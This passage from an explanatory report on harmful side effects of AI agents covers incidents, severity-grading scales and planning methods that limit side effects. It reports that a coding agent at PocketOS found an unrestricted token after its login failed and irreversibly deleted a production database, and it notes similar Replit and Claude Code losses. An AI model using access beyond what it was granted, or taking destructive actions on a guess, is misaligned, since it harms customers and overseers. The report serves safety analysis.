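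The agent had permission to do this because it found a token, a string that programs use as a password, stored elsewhere in the system. Nothing limited what the token could do, according to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*. Rental businesses lost access to recent reservations and customer records. At that point, PocketOS had restored only a backup with significant gaps.

The agent's bad guess became a disaster because of the setting. A token limited to the test environment would have stopped the command. A confirmation step might have too, if a person had answered it. Backups kept elsewhere would have limited the loss to changes made since the last copy.

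Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the agent, since a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The facts about the setting are better supported because Railway confirmed the important ones. Abdelwahab, writing for the company, says that the agent found a long-lived token and that the deletion ran immediately with no way to undo it. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since recovered the database and extended the 48-hour undo to commands sent by programs. Tom's Hardware read Abdelwahab's post as admitting some of the blame.

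People had faced the same danger. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume with the same command on 13 April 2026 and losing his live data. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The mistake was therefore severe whether a person or an agent made it, because it could not be undone. The agent made the mistake more likely by looking for another way in when its own login failed.

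The PocketOS deletion turned out to be reversible, but the customer could not reverse it and had no way of knowing that anyone else could. Railway happened to hold a snapshot, a copy of the volume from an earlier moment. Restoring it limited the harm, but until then the rental businesses were no better off than if the data had been lost permanently.

The new undo also covers only some deletions. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased data inside a database but left the volume in place. The customer asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received, and Railway replied that the situations were very different because its snapshots protect against the loss of a volume. An agent with permission to run commands inside a database can therefore destroy its contents without triggering the 48-hour delay.

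PocketOS was not the first company to lose live data to an agent. Qu and colleagues report that in July 2025 an agent built by Replit, which offers AI coding tools, destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. The number of records or files lost is a poor guide to severity, since losing 1,200 test entries with a backup would hardly matter, while losing 1,200 customer records with no other copy could cripple a small firm. A Claude Code user lost about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, but they belonged to a personal project.

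### The deleted television edit

In October 2026, several outlets reported a similar-looking loss. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, vanished from a server at its production company, Mastiff. The backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the team has to edit the whole season again. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. TechRadar quotes Aftonbladet, the newspaper that broke the story, as saying several hundred days of work were gone.

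The claim that an AI agent deleted the season rests on Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, who said that Mastiff had let an agent into the server. TV4's explanation changed. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first blamed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about AI. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no independently acting AI agent was involved, but noted that most production companies now use AI. Later, TV4 announced that its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

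Lindqvist's middle statement left open the possibility that an agent had acted on someone's bad instructions. The final statement ruled that out, and *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports it as a flat denial. TV4 has published no details of its investigation, so outsiders can't check either version. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treats the matter as disputed, which seems right. The case should not be counted as an AI incident unless better evidence appears.

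It is still useful for judging severity, because the size of the loss does not depend on who deleted the work. At PocketOS, the customer and the hosting company had opposing interests but agreed on the main facts, and the hosting company recovered the data. In the Swedish case, nobody has reported recovering the edit. The footage survived, so people can redo the work, but this takes several hundred days and means missing a season. A working backup would have made the deletion a minor incident. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* makes the same point.

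### How many agent actions are irreversible

These cases are memorable because they went badly, so they can't show how often agents could do such damage. The best available figures come from Anthropic's study of tool calls, in which only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the tool calls, about 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way.

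If 0.8 percent of tool calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take four irreversible actions a day. The rate varies widely between agents. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most edits are easy to undo, while an agent that answers customers may send irreversible messages all day. Most of those messages are presumably what the customer wanted. The 0.8 percent therefore measures how often a mistake would be permanent, and the share of actions that did permanent harm must be far lower.

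The classifications also came from Claude, which had each action's immediate context but not the customer's whole system. It could not determine whether a hosting company kept a snapshot, or whether the backups were on the volume that a command was about to delete. This would have made the PocketOS command hard to classify. Anthropic found that Claude often reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below 73 percent. The data cover only Anthropic's customers, in late 2025 and early 2026.

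Human involvement is also less common on harder tasks. It appeared in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

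Watching the agent would not have helped at PocketOS, because a single command did all the damage. Approval in advance could have helped, but Anthropic warns that requiring it for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless edits a day is likely to approve the harmful one too. Human involvement can fail even when someone is paying attention to the agent. For example, ITPro reports that Meta suffered a breach after one of its engineers blindly followed an agent's advice.

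The low share of irreversible actions suggests a compromise in which a person confirms only those. At Anthropic's average rate, that would mean eight requests per 1,000 tool calls. However, something has to recognise which actions are irreversible. By its own account, the PocketOS agent assumed that its command would affect only the test environment, so it might not have requested confirmation. Railway's system held the information that the agent lacked, namely which volume the command would delete and that the backups were on it. A confirmation request or a delay built into that system would have applied regardless of what the agent assumed.

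## Grading a side effect

An operator needs an estimate of a side effect's harm before placing the effect in one of the three bands (mild, significant or safety-critical). A grader can start by describing the effect, naming who bears it, and judging both the harm done and the harm that was likely. The grader then considers reversibility, exposure and the chance of detection before assigning a grade. This working method combines elements of several safety standards but has not been validated.

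In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent that manages calendars to free one person's afternoon. The agent does so, but also cancels entries on other calendars without being asked.

### From description to grade

The description should cover what the user asked for, what the agent did, what changed and when somebody noticed. It should leave out verdicts such as "glitch" or "disaster". In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) says that commentary in the original incident reports had contributed to wrong severity ratings. In his tool, a language model therefore summarises an incident and lists the harms first, then rates their severity in a separate step that leaves out the commentary.

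The description also has to connect the agent's behaviour to the harm. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counts an event as harm from AI only if the AI's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. If a colleague called off a meeting before the agent deleted it from the calendar, the agent did not cause the loss of that meeting, even if its log makes it look that way.

The person who gave the agent its task may bear none of the harm. If an agent frees a clinic receptionist's afternoon by cancelling appointments, the patients bear the harm, and a grader who asks only the receptionist will hear that the task went well. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* (Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond) suggests labelling harms by who suffers them and how, and distinguishes harm to individuals, to groups and to society. A list of the people affected can show which kind of harm occurred.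 If the agent cancelled every appointment that had no email address attached, older patients may have lost the most, which would make this a harm to a group as well as to individuals.

The grader then judges the harm that occurred and the harm that was likely separately. For the likely harm, the grader considers circumstances that the agent did not control and that could easily have been different, such as whether anyone looked at the calendar that evening. The grader must exclude far-fetched circumstances, because otherwise every cancelled check-up would count as a potential death.

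Undoing an action may not undo its consequences. Many calendars keep deleted entries, so a deleted appointment can be restored in seconds, but restoring it doesn't help a user who has already missed the appointment. To grade reversibility, the grader should find out who can reverse the harm, how long they have, and what loss would remain afterwards.

To estimate exposure, the grader needs to know how often users ask the agent to clear a calendar and how many calendars its account can edit. The chance of detection is the chance that someone notices in time to limit the harm. A deleted appointment is harder to notice than a wrong one because it leaves a blank space that looks like free time.

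The severity of a side effect depends on the harm, its reversibility, the chance of timely detection and the number of people harmed by a single event. The number of events per year does not affect severity, so the grader records it separately. Assigning the grade last makes it harder to select facts that fit a conclusion. If the facts are uncertain, the grader can give a range. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) similarly uses a language model to estimate a lower and an upper bound for the amount of harm in each incident.

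### Scales from engineering

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sorts mishaps with military equipment into four severity categories. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a revision from September 2023 as the current edition. The 2012 text has these thresholds:

| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
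| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant, irreversible |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | Significant, reversible |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million | Moderate, reversible |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

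A side effect belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria. The standard defines severity by potential consequences, so the grader applies the table to what could have happened. Anything in the top two categories is safety-critical regardless of what the operator then decides to do, which avoids the circularity in the three bands.

Probability has its own scale, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), with F for hazards that no longer exist. A grader writes the severity number before the probability letter, so 1A means a catastrophic mishap that is likely to occur often. Each probability level has one description for a single item and another for a whole fleet. A mishap that will probably happen at some time in the life of one vehicle will happen several times across the fleet. The same applies to a software agent with thousands of users.

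The financial thresholds suit an organisation large enough to buy aircraft. The table grades a $90,000 loss as Negligible, but a loss that size could close a small company, so anyone who adopts the table should change the figures. The standard allows tailored definitions if they receive formal approval.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, adds controllability as a third factor. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for fatal injuries or ones the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and depends on how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and depends on how easily the driver or other people can avoid the harm. Together, the three classes determine how strict the safety requirements are, from level A up to level D. Only S3, E4 and C3 together lead to level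 D. Each step down in any class lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management is enough.

Controllability is the most useful of these ideas for software. For the scheduling agent, it would be the chance that someone notices the cancellations and can still reverse them. The severity classes are less useful because they cover only bodily injury, so the loss of a company's database would be S0. ISO 26262 was also written for malfunctions, and a car that soaks a pedestrian while driving at the speed its planner chose is working as designed. A grader can still borrow the three classes for such a case.

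### Scales for AI incidents

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out vocabulary for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an AI incident as one that does, directly or indirectly. The definitions cover harm to health, property, communities and the environment; violations of rights; and disruption of critical infrastructure.

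An incident is serious if it involves a death, serious harm of one of the other kinds, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

These terms clearly separate what happened from what could have happened, but they are too coarse to serve as the only scale. Financial harm counts as harm to property and has no minimum, so ten minutes of lost staff time could count as an AI incident, and the next level up is a serious incident. The word "irreversible" is also awkward, since nearly every infrastructure breakdown ends eventually. Perset and Aranda acknowledge that seriousness depends heavily on context and expect jurisdictions to define it differently.

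MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has a finer scale, with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model rates each incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, for each of 13 kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and psychological harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a related scale with ten kinds of harm when it asked experts to forecast the effects of AI, and published the definition of every level.

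On the five-level FutureTech scale, severe injuries without loss of life are Minor, the second level, and 1 to 99 casualties are Substantial, the third. Under MIL-STD-882E, a single death puts a mishap in the top category. The FutureTech scale extends to more than a million deaths, a range that a clinic doesn't need. If a clinic adopted the scale unchanged, it would have to grade the loss of a patient's leg as Minor.

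On the FutureTech scale, a death and a financial loss of $2 million are both Substantial. Mylius, whose work the scale draws on, says he does not claim that the levels are equivalent across different kinds of harm. A grader can use the levels to compare one financial loss with another, but not to compare a financial loss with an injury.

Some researchers grade a whole application rather than an event. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) puts scheduling in a Moderate tier, where failures have limited consequences, and healthcare in a Critical tier, where the harm is irreversible. An agent that schedules appointments for a clinic belongs in both. The review also rates twelve examples of agent failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting the failure beforehand. These four criteria are a sensible checklist,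 but the ratings should not be treated as measurements, because the review describes them as illustrative and not empirically validated.

### How far graders agree

Two people who apply the same scale to the same case often reach different grades. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each of ten incidents, making 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is usually interpreted as only "fair". Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. The same reviewers reached 0.56 when they sorted the incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

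Ten incidents are too few to estimate kappa precisely. Kappa can also be low when most ratings fall on the same level, even if the raters usually agree. That may have happened here, since a typical incident causes only a few of the ten kinds of harm and the rest would be rated Negligible. Still, the result does not support trusting a single person's grade.

Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had originally agreed with each other. This is a low standard, and the comparison probably favours the models, because a consensus reached after discussion should be less erratic than one person's first impression. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, giving the same answer 94 percent of the time on average when the researchers repeated a question, though a consistent model can still repeat a mistake.

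In an earlier check of the tracker, Mylius estimated that the severity ratings of about 20 percent of incidents differed from a human's by one or two levels. Differences were more common for harms rated from the wording of the reports than for those with numerical thresholds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found a similar weakness in human judgement. Its raters classified a sample of 150 incidents involving children and agreed acceptably on the kind of harm, but only moderately on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

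Scales with observable criteria should help with grading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends validated injury scales such as KABCO, a five-level scale that American road safety agencies use, ranging from a death to property damage only. No comparable scale covers lost appointments or deleted files, so two people should grade such cases separately, compare their reasons, and record both original grades. If the grades differ widely, the graders may have assumed different facts, such as whether a backup existed.

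### The scheduling agent in three settings

Suppose the agent makes the same mistake in three places. In an office, it cancels three internal meetings, and an assistant restores them within ten minutes. In a clinic, it cancels 40 appointments one evening, and the staff discover this the next morning. In a hospital, it cancels one appointment for an urgent treatment, and the patient misses the treatment.

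| | Three internal meetings | 40 clinic appointments | One urgent treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | The colleagues invited | 40 patients and the clinic's staff | One patient |
| Harm done | Ten minutes of work | Wasted journeys and delayed care | Urgent care missed |
| Likely harm | A missed meeting or two | Longer illness for some patients | Lasting injury or death |
| Reversibility | Complete | Entries can come back, but some slots are lost | None once the time for treatment has passed |
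| Exposure | Every request to clear a calendar | The same, with every patient's booking in reach | Only requests that touch urgent bookings |
| Detection | Within minutes | After a night | Too late |
| Band | Mild | Significant | Safety-critical |
| MIL-STD-882E | Negligible | Marginal | Catastrophic |

The number of deleted entries is again a poor measure of severity, since the hospital lost only one. Cost is also a poor measure. If rebooking takes $150 of staff time per patient, rebooking the clinic's 40 appointments costs $6,000, which is Negligible in MIL-STD-882E. The clinic's case is Marginal only because a delayed appointment could keep a patient ill for longer.

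That grade is also provisional. When the staff discover the gap in the morning, they know that 40 patients have lost their appointments but may not know why each one was coming. One of them may have needed an urgent injection that day. Until someone has read the list, the clinic should treat the case as safety-critical, because a wrong guess harms the patient, and the harm grows by the hour. If every appointment turns out to be routine, the clinic can lower the grade.

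Under the OECD's definitions, the cancelled meetings are at most an AI incident, and the clinic's lost appointments are an incident. The missed treatment is a serious incident if the patient suffers serious harm, and otherwise a serious hazard.

A developer who has seen only the office case can't conclude that the fault is mild. If the company also sells the agent to hospitals, it has to grade the fault again for hospital use.

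### Common mistakes in grading

Failure mode and effects analysis is an engineering method for listing how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. PTC's *US MIL-STD-1629* describes a military version from 1980 that classifies each failure by severity and then combines this with its probability. Many users of the method calculate a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

S is the failure's rank for severity, O for how often it occurs, and D for how hard it is to detect, each usually from 1 to 10. If the agent's developer scored the cancelled meetings 2 × 9 × 5 = 90 and the missed treatment 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, the developer would deal with the meetings first.

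The severity scores only rank the harms. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but there is no reason to think it is five times as bad. If the developer had labelled the top severity 12 instead of 10, the order of the ranks would be the same, but the missed treatment would score 96 and come first. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) recommends using severity data only for its order, because precise scores for harm from AI are often arbitrary or inconsistent.

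The remedy is to keep the severity and probability ranks separate and look up their combination in a table, as the Department of Defense does. Its table puts a critical but improbable mishap at medium risk and a negligible but occasional one at low risk. If the severity categories were numbered from 1 to 4 and the probability levels from 1 to 5, with 1 the lowest, multiplying the two ranks would give 3 for both mishaps. Multiplication is fine for real quantities, such as hours lost per event and events per year.

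Adding up ranks causes the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* weights self-driving car incidents by severity and totals the weights over time. The total appears to rise, but the trend is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.078). Only three incidents received the highest rating in the data, which has a weight of 10, so a different weight could change the trend. According to the paper, its ratings also reflect analysts' views about national security, which may not match the severity of a crash.

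Another mistake is to grade a near miss by its lucky outcome. Suppose the hospital patient happens to phone that morning to ask about parking. The receptionist finds no booking, and the patient still gets the treatment on time. The only harm is a few minutes of confusion. On a scale of actual harm, such as the one in MIT's tracker, an event with no reported harm is Negligible, the same grade as a trivial fault.

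The grader should record both the actual and the likely harm, and the operator should act on the worse of the two. The OECD's terms already allow for this, since they count near misses as hazards. The phone call was luck, so the fault is as dangerous as if nobody had called. Similarly, the Waymo that floodwater swept into a creek in San Antonio was empty, but it could have had a passenger.

Grading by likely harm may make every fault look grave, and staff may soon ignore the grades. To limit this risk, the grader can be required to name the circumstance that prevented the harm and explain why it might easily have been absent. The parking question passes this test, but a harm that depends on five unlikely coincidences does not.

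Averaging can hide a grave harm to a few people. If 39 of the clinic's 40 appointments were routine check-ups and one was for chemotherapy, a grader might give each check-up 1 point and the chemotherapy 4 points on a four-point scale. The average, 1.075, rounds down to the lowest grade. The grader should instead grade the harm to the worst-affected person or group, and state how many others suffered a lesser harm. MIT FutureTech similarly told its experts to use the highest level when an event could cause several kinds of harm.

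The opposite mistake is to grade each small harm correctly but never add them up. Einarsson and colleagues report that participants at a 2023 workshop on AI safety described the accumulation of small harms as "death by a thousand cuts" and considered a system's scale as important as its direct impact on each person. Perset and Aranda included any "series of events" in their definitions partly because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Incident databases are of little help here. MIT's tracker rates incidents one at a time, and Hoffmann points out that many AI harms never appear as separate incidents.

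An operator can log small side effects by cause, total them at regular intervals, and grade the total as well as each event. Suppose the scheduling agent wastes ten minutes a day at each of 2,000 offices. That is about 333 hours a day, or $20,000 if an hour of work costs $60. The total loss exceeds the Negligible category of MIL-STD-882E after five working days and becomes Critical after 50.

Even after 50 days, few people would call the agent safety-critical because of the total harm, since no single person has lost much. The total should therefore appear in hours or dollars alongside the grade of the single event, without replacing it, because the total can justify a repair that one cancelled meeting would not.

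## Tolerating or reducing a side effect while the system runs

An operator who has graded a side effect as mild or significant can keep the system running and either accept the side effect or reduce it. For example, Oregon State University's collection of cases includes a Roomba that chips paint. Its owner can put up with the chips, have the machine clean more slowly near the woodwork, or fit padding to the skirting boards. The right choice depends on how much harm people will accept and how much performance they would give up to avoid it.

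### What users are willing to tolerate

In a 2021 user study, Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein asked people about a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor and a self-driving car that gives its passengers a bumpy ride over potholes and brakes sharply at stop signs. Saisubramanian reports in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* that they recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a preliminary questionnaire, they invited 300 to take the main surveys and obtained 183 valid responses for each system.

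*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports percentages from surveys that recruited participants in the same way and asked about the same side effects. It analyses 180 valid responses per system instead of 183, but these are probably the same surveys.

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% for bumps, 57% for hard braking |
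| Average tolerance score, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust may suffer if the side effect persists | 34% | 43% |
| Would change the surroundings to help | 74% | 93% |

The two figures for the car show that tolerance depends on severity, since a majority accepted hard braking but far more accepted bumps. The trust figures suggest that many people would tolerate a side effect only for a while. More than a third of respondents asked about the robot, and nearly half of those asked about the car, either expected to lose trust if nothing improved or gave neither answer in the table. Those who gave neither answer presumably chose the lowest level of trust offered, that the system was not capable.

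Respondents were also willing to help by putting a protective sheet on the surface for the robot, or by installing a sensor for the car that detects potholes and limits the speed. Of those who would fit the sheet, 64 percent (a little under half of all respondents) would pay $10 for it. About 62 percent would pay $50 for the sensor. Saisubramanian adds that people were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route. They were more positive about this for the car, which she attributes to human drivers also taking longer routes to avoid bumpy roads.

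These answers are about imagined systems, and someone who says in a survey that they would tolerate a wet wall may feel differently after wiping it down every day for a month. The researchers invited only people over 30, whom they expected to answer more carefully, so the percentages may not hold for younger users.

### Bystanders

In both surveys, the people who benefited from the system also bore its side effects. The robot cleans its owner's floor but wets the wall, and the car takes its passenger somewhere but jolts them on the way. If they accept this trade-off, few others have grounds to object.

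Saisubramanian and colleagues define the tolerance parameter in their penalty as the user's tolerance, but a side effect can affect people who aren't users and haven't accepted it. Suppose a self-driving car saves its passenger one minute by going through a puddle at full speed, and soaks four people at a bus stop. The passenger, who is the user, could have a very high tolerance for this, but that doesn't measure how much the four people mind.

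Bystanders can dislike even very mild side effects. *Robots Have Been Seen and Not Heard* (2024) compared the reactions of people who watched videos of five robots with those of people who watched silent versions. People who heard the robots' operating noise had significantly more negative perceptions. The viewers got no useful work from the robots, so they were roughly in the position of bystanders, though a short video is a poor substitute for living next to a noisy machine.

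Mild harms that are spread widely have a fair defence. People constantly impose small nuisances on each other, and requiring every pedestrian's consent would end all driving. Today's pedestrian may also be tomorrow's passenger, so the harms and benefits could even out. This defence is much weaker when the same people bear the harm repeatedly, such as residents who never use robotaxis but live beside a puddle on a popular route.

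An operator therefore needs to ask the people who bear the harm when setting the penalty, or at least give them an easy way to complain. The operator can also let users reduce the harm to others from its default level but not increase it. For example, a passenger could accept a bumpier ride to arrive sooner, but could not make the car rougher on pedestrians than the default.

### Slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an agent two objectives in order of priority. The first is to do its assigned task as well as possible, and the second is to keep the penalty for side effects low. If the order were strict, the second objective would only break ties. A car would choose a dry road over an equally fast one with puddles, but it would not take even a slightly slower road to avoid a puddle.

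Slack relaxes this order. It is the largest loss in task performance allowed in order to avoid side effects, in the units of the task itself, such as minutes. The planner finds the best possible result on the task while ignoring side effects. It then considers every plan whose result falls short of the best by no more than the slack, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. If several plans have the same penalty, it chooses the one that does the task best. In symbols, it chooses the plan π that

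minimises P(π), subject to V\* − V(π) ≤ δ.

P(π) is the expected penalty of the plan π, V(π) is its expected result on the task, V\* is the best expected result of any plan, and δ (delta) is the slack. The planner has few plans to choose from if the slack is too small, but the agent may neglect its task to avoid side effects if the slack is very large.

The slack normally reflects the user's preferences, but an algorithm can calculate how much slack it would take to avoid the side effect completely:

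1. Find the best plan for the task, ignoring side effects, and record its expected result.
2. Disable every action that can cause the side effect.
3. Find the best plan that uses only the remaining actions, and record its expected result.
4. Return the difference between the two results. If step 3 found no plan, return infinity.

The algorithm works only once the agent has learned which actions cause the side effect. An infinite result means that the agent cannot complete its task without causing the side effect, however mild or severe it is. For example, a robot that has to cross a fully carpeted room gets an infinite result even if it leaves only a little dust. No loss of performance would be enough to avoid the side effect, so the user has to choose a finite slack, which limits the loss allowed. The planner then reduces the side effect as far as that slack permits.

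Suppose a robot can carry a box along three routes. Each step adds a penalty of one unit, with no discounting, so later steps count as much as earlier ones.

| Route | Steps beyond the shortest | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0 | 10 |
| 13 steps | 3 | 5 |
| 16 steps | 6 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot takes the 10-step route and incurs the full penalty of 10. Avoiding the side effect completely requires a slack of 16 − 10 = 6, which is what the algorithm returns. If a user finds the 16-step route too slow and allows a slack of only 3, the robot takes the 13-step route, which halves the penalty. A slack of 2 would make no difference, because no other route is within 2 steps of the shortest.

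The algorithm does not check whether avoiding the side effect completely is worth the extra steps. If the 13-step route had a penalty of 1, the last three extra steps would remove only that one unit, but the algorithm would still return 6. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest showing the user the outcomes for several values of slack, much as the table does here.

The more common approach is to multiply the penalty by a weight and add it to the number of steps. The 10-step route has the lowest total if the weight is below 0.6, and the 16-step route has the lowest if it is above. At exactly 0.6, all three routes total 16. No weight makes the 13-step route the single best choice, even though a user might reasonably prefer it. The user would also have to decide how many extra steps it is worth taking to keep the rug clean, while slack requires only a limit on the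 extra steps.

The example applies the slack, δ, to the whole route, but the formal definition in the 2022 paper divides it into an allowance for each decision. In the paper's experiments, each step of delay reduces a cost's weight by 5 percent, which makes the allowance (1 − 0.95) × δ, or a twentieth of the slack. The robot can choose an action only if doing so loses no more than this allowance. The discounted allowances add up to δ, so the total loss stays within the slack. Taken literally, however, the rule can exclude a detour whose total extra cost is within the slack, because the robot commits to all of that cost at a single junction.

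### Strict and lenient feedback

The planner needs to know the penalties, but a newly deployed agent usually doesn't know them. In the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a statistical model to predict the penalty in situations it has not yet encountered, and plans again using the predictions.

People can approve or disapprove of an action more easily than they can state its exact penalty. Few could say, for example, whether a scuff on the floor rates a 4 or a 6. Exact penalties would be ideal, but the agent instead records a penalty of zero for an approved action and a fixed penalty for a disapproved one. In the experiments, the fixed penalty was the largest in the problem.

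A strict judge, who rejects every side effect, makes mild and severe ones look alike to the agent, while a lenient judge, who rejects only severe ones, makes the mild ones look harmless. The two judges lead to different mistakes on the three routes when the penalty is fixed at 10 and only the 10-step route counts as severe.

| Feedback | Slack of 3 | Slack of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | 13 steps, real penalty 5 | 16 steps, real penalty 0 |
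| Strict approval | 10 steps, real penalty 10 | 16 steps, real penalty 0 |
| Lenient approval | 13 steps, real penalty 5 | 13 steps, real penalty 5 |

With strict approval and a slack of 3, the 10-step and 13-step routes seem equally bad, so the robot takes the shorter one and causes the worse side effect. With lenient approval and a slack of 6, the 13-step route seems harmless, so the robot takes it, even though the user has allowed enough slack for a longer route with no side effects.

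Strict approval is therefore the better choice if the agent can avoid the side effect entirely within the slack. If it can't, it has to choose between harms and needs to know which is worse. More detailed approval would help in both cases, for example by letting the judge label an action harmless, mild or severe. Saisubramanian and colleagues say their method can support this, but they tested only the two simple kinds of approval.

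People can also correct the agent while it works, or demonstrate the task. Corrections need constant supervision, and the agent assumes that every action except the one the person prescribed is unacceptable. Demonstrations are easier to provide, but the agent learns nothing about places the demonstrator did not visit. It also treats any difference between its plan and the demonstration as a sign of a side effect, even if the difference only reflects the person's habits. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) had already reported that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases.

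An agent can also explore by trying actions at random and recording the penalties. This is dangerous with a real car, so the researchers suggest using a simulator, though a designer still has to specify the penalties in it.

No amount of feedback will help if the agent's model lacks the relevant detail. For example, if a car's model leaves out puddles and pedestrians, two streets that differ only in these are identical in the model. Someone who approves of high speed on one street and disapproves of it on the other will then seem to contradict themselves.

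### Changing the surroundings

Sometimes it is easier to change the agent's environment than to change the agent. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. Someone can roll up the rug or cover it with a sheet so the robot can keep pushing its box along the same path. Amazon did something similar to improve the performance of its warehouse robots, covering skylights to reduce glare and turning air conditioning units to blow sideways.

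The method involves two parties. The agent plans its task and shows a few sample routes to a designer, who is usually the user. The designer estimates the penalty for the side effects on these routes. If the penalty is higher than the designer will tolerate, the designer picks the change with the greatest net benefit:

net benefit = penalty before the change − penalty after it − cost of the change

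For example, if the robot knocks over a vase at a penalty of 5 and moving the vase costs 1, the net benefit of moving it is 4. The agent then plans again with the change in place. The designer reverses the change if the agent can no longer do its task within its slack, or if the side effect has not decreased. The agent and designer repeat these steps until the penalty is tolerable, no changes are left to try, or no remaining change has a positive net benefit.

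Shaping can remove side effects that the agent cannot avoid. If rugs cover the whole floor, every route crosses them, but a sheet can still protect them. Shaping also works when the agent cannot learn about the side effect, and users can often do it themselves. Extensive changes to the agent's model would probably require suspending the agent and testing it thoroughly before it is used again, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein consider inefficient for a side effect that isn't safety-critical.

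The same approach makes sense for software. Separate backups, which PocketOS lacked, and a longer undo period, which Railway later added, limit the damage without changing the agent.

The main limitation is that the designer must control the surroundings. A car's owner can't fill a pothole in a public road the way a homeowner can move a rug, so in the researchers' simulated city, the designers were the authorities that manage the roads. The authority may do best to lower the speed limit on a damaged stretch that cars rarely use, and to fill the potholes on one that many cars use. This also partly answers the objection about bystanders, since a road authority is responsible to pedestrians as well as passengers.

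Predicting the agent's behavior from a few sample routes is also difficult, because the samples may miss a situation in which it causes harm. Permanent changes can interfere with later tasks or other machines, and may create new side effects. For example, a sheet that protects a rug from one robot could jam the wheels of another. None of the available changes is guaranteed to reduce the side effect to a tolerable level.

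Shaping also shifts work and expense onto the user. Many people in the survey said they would pay for a protective sheet, but this hardly excuses a manufacturer for selling a vacuum cleaner known to wet the walls. Users' willingness to help better justifies shaping as a temporary measure than as a substitute for a repair.

### Tests in grid worlds

In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the feedback methods in the simulated driving task described earlier and in a task where a robot pushes a box, with the same grid size and penalties. They used five maps for each task and averaged the results over 100 trials. They compared the methods with an agent that knew all the penalties and an agent that knew none.

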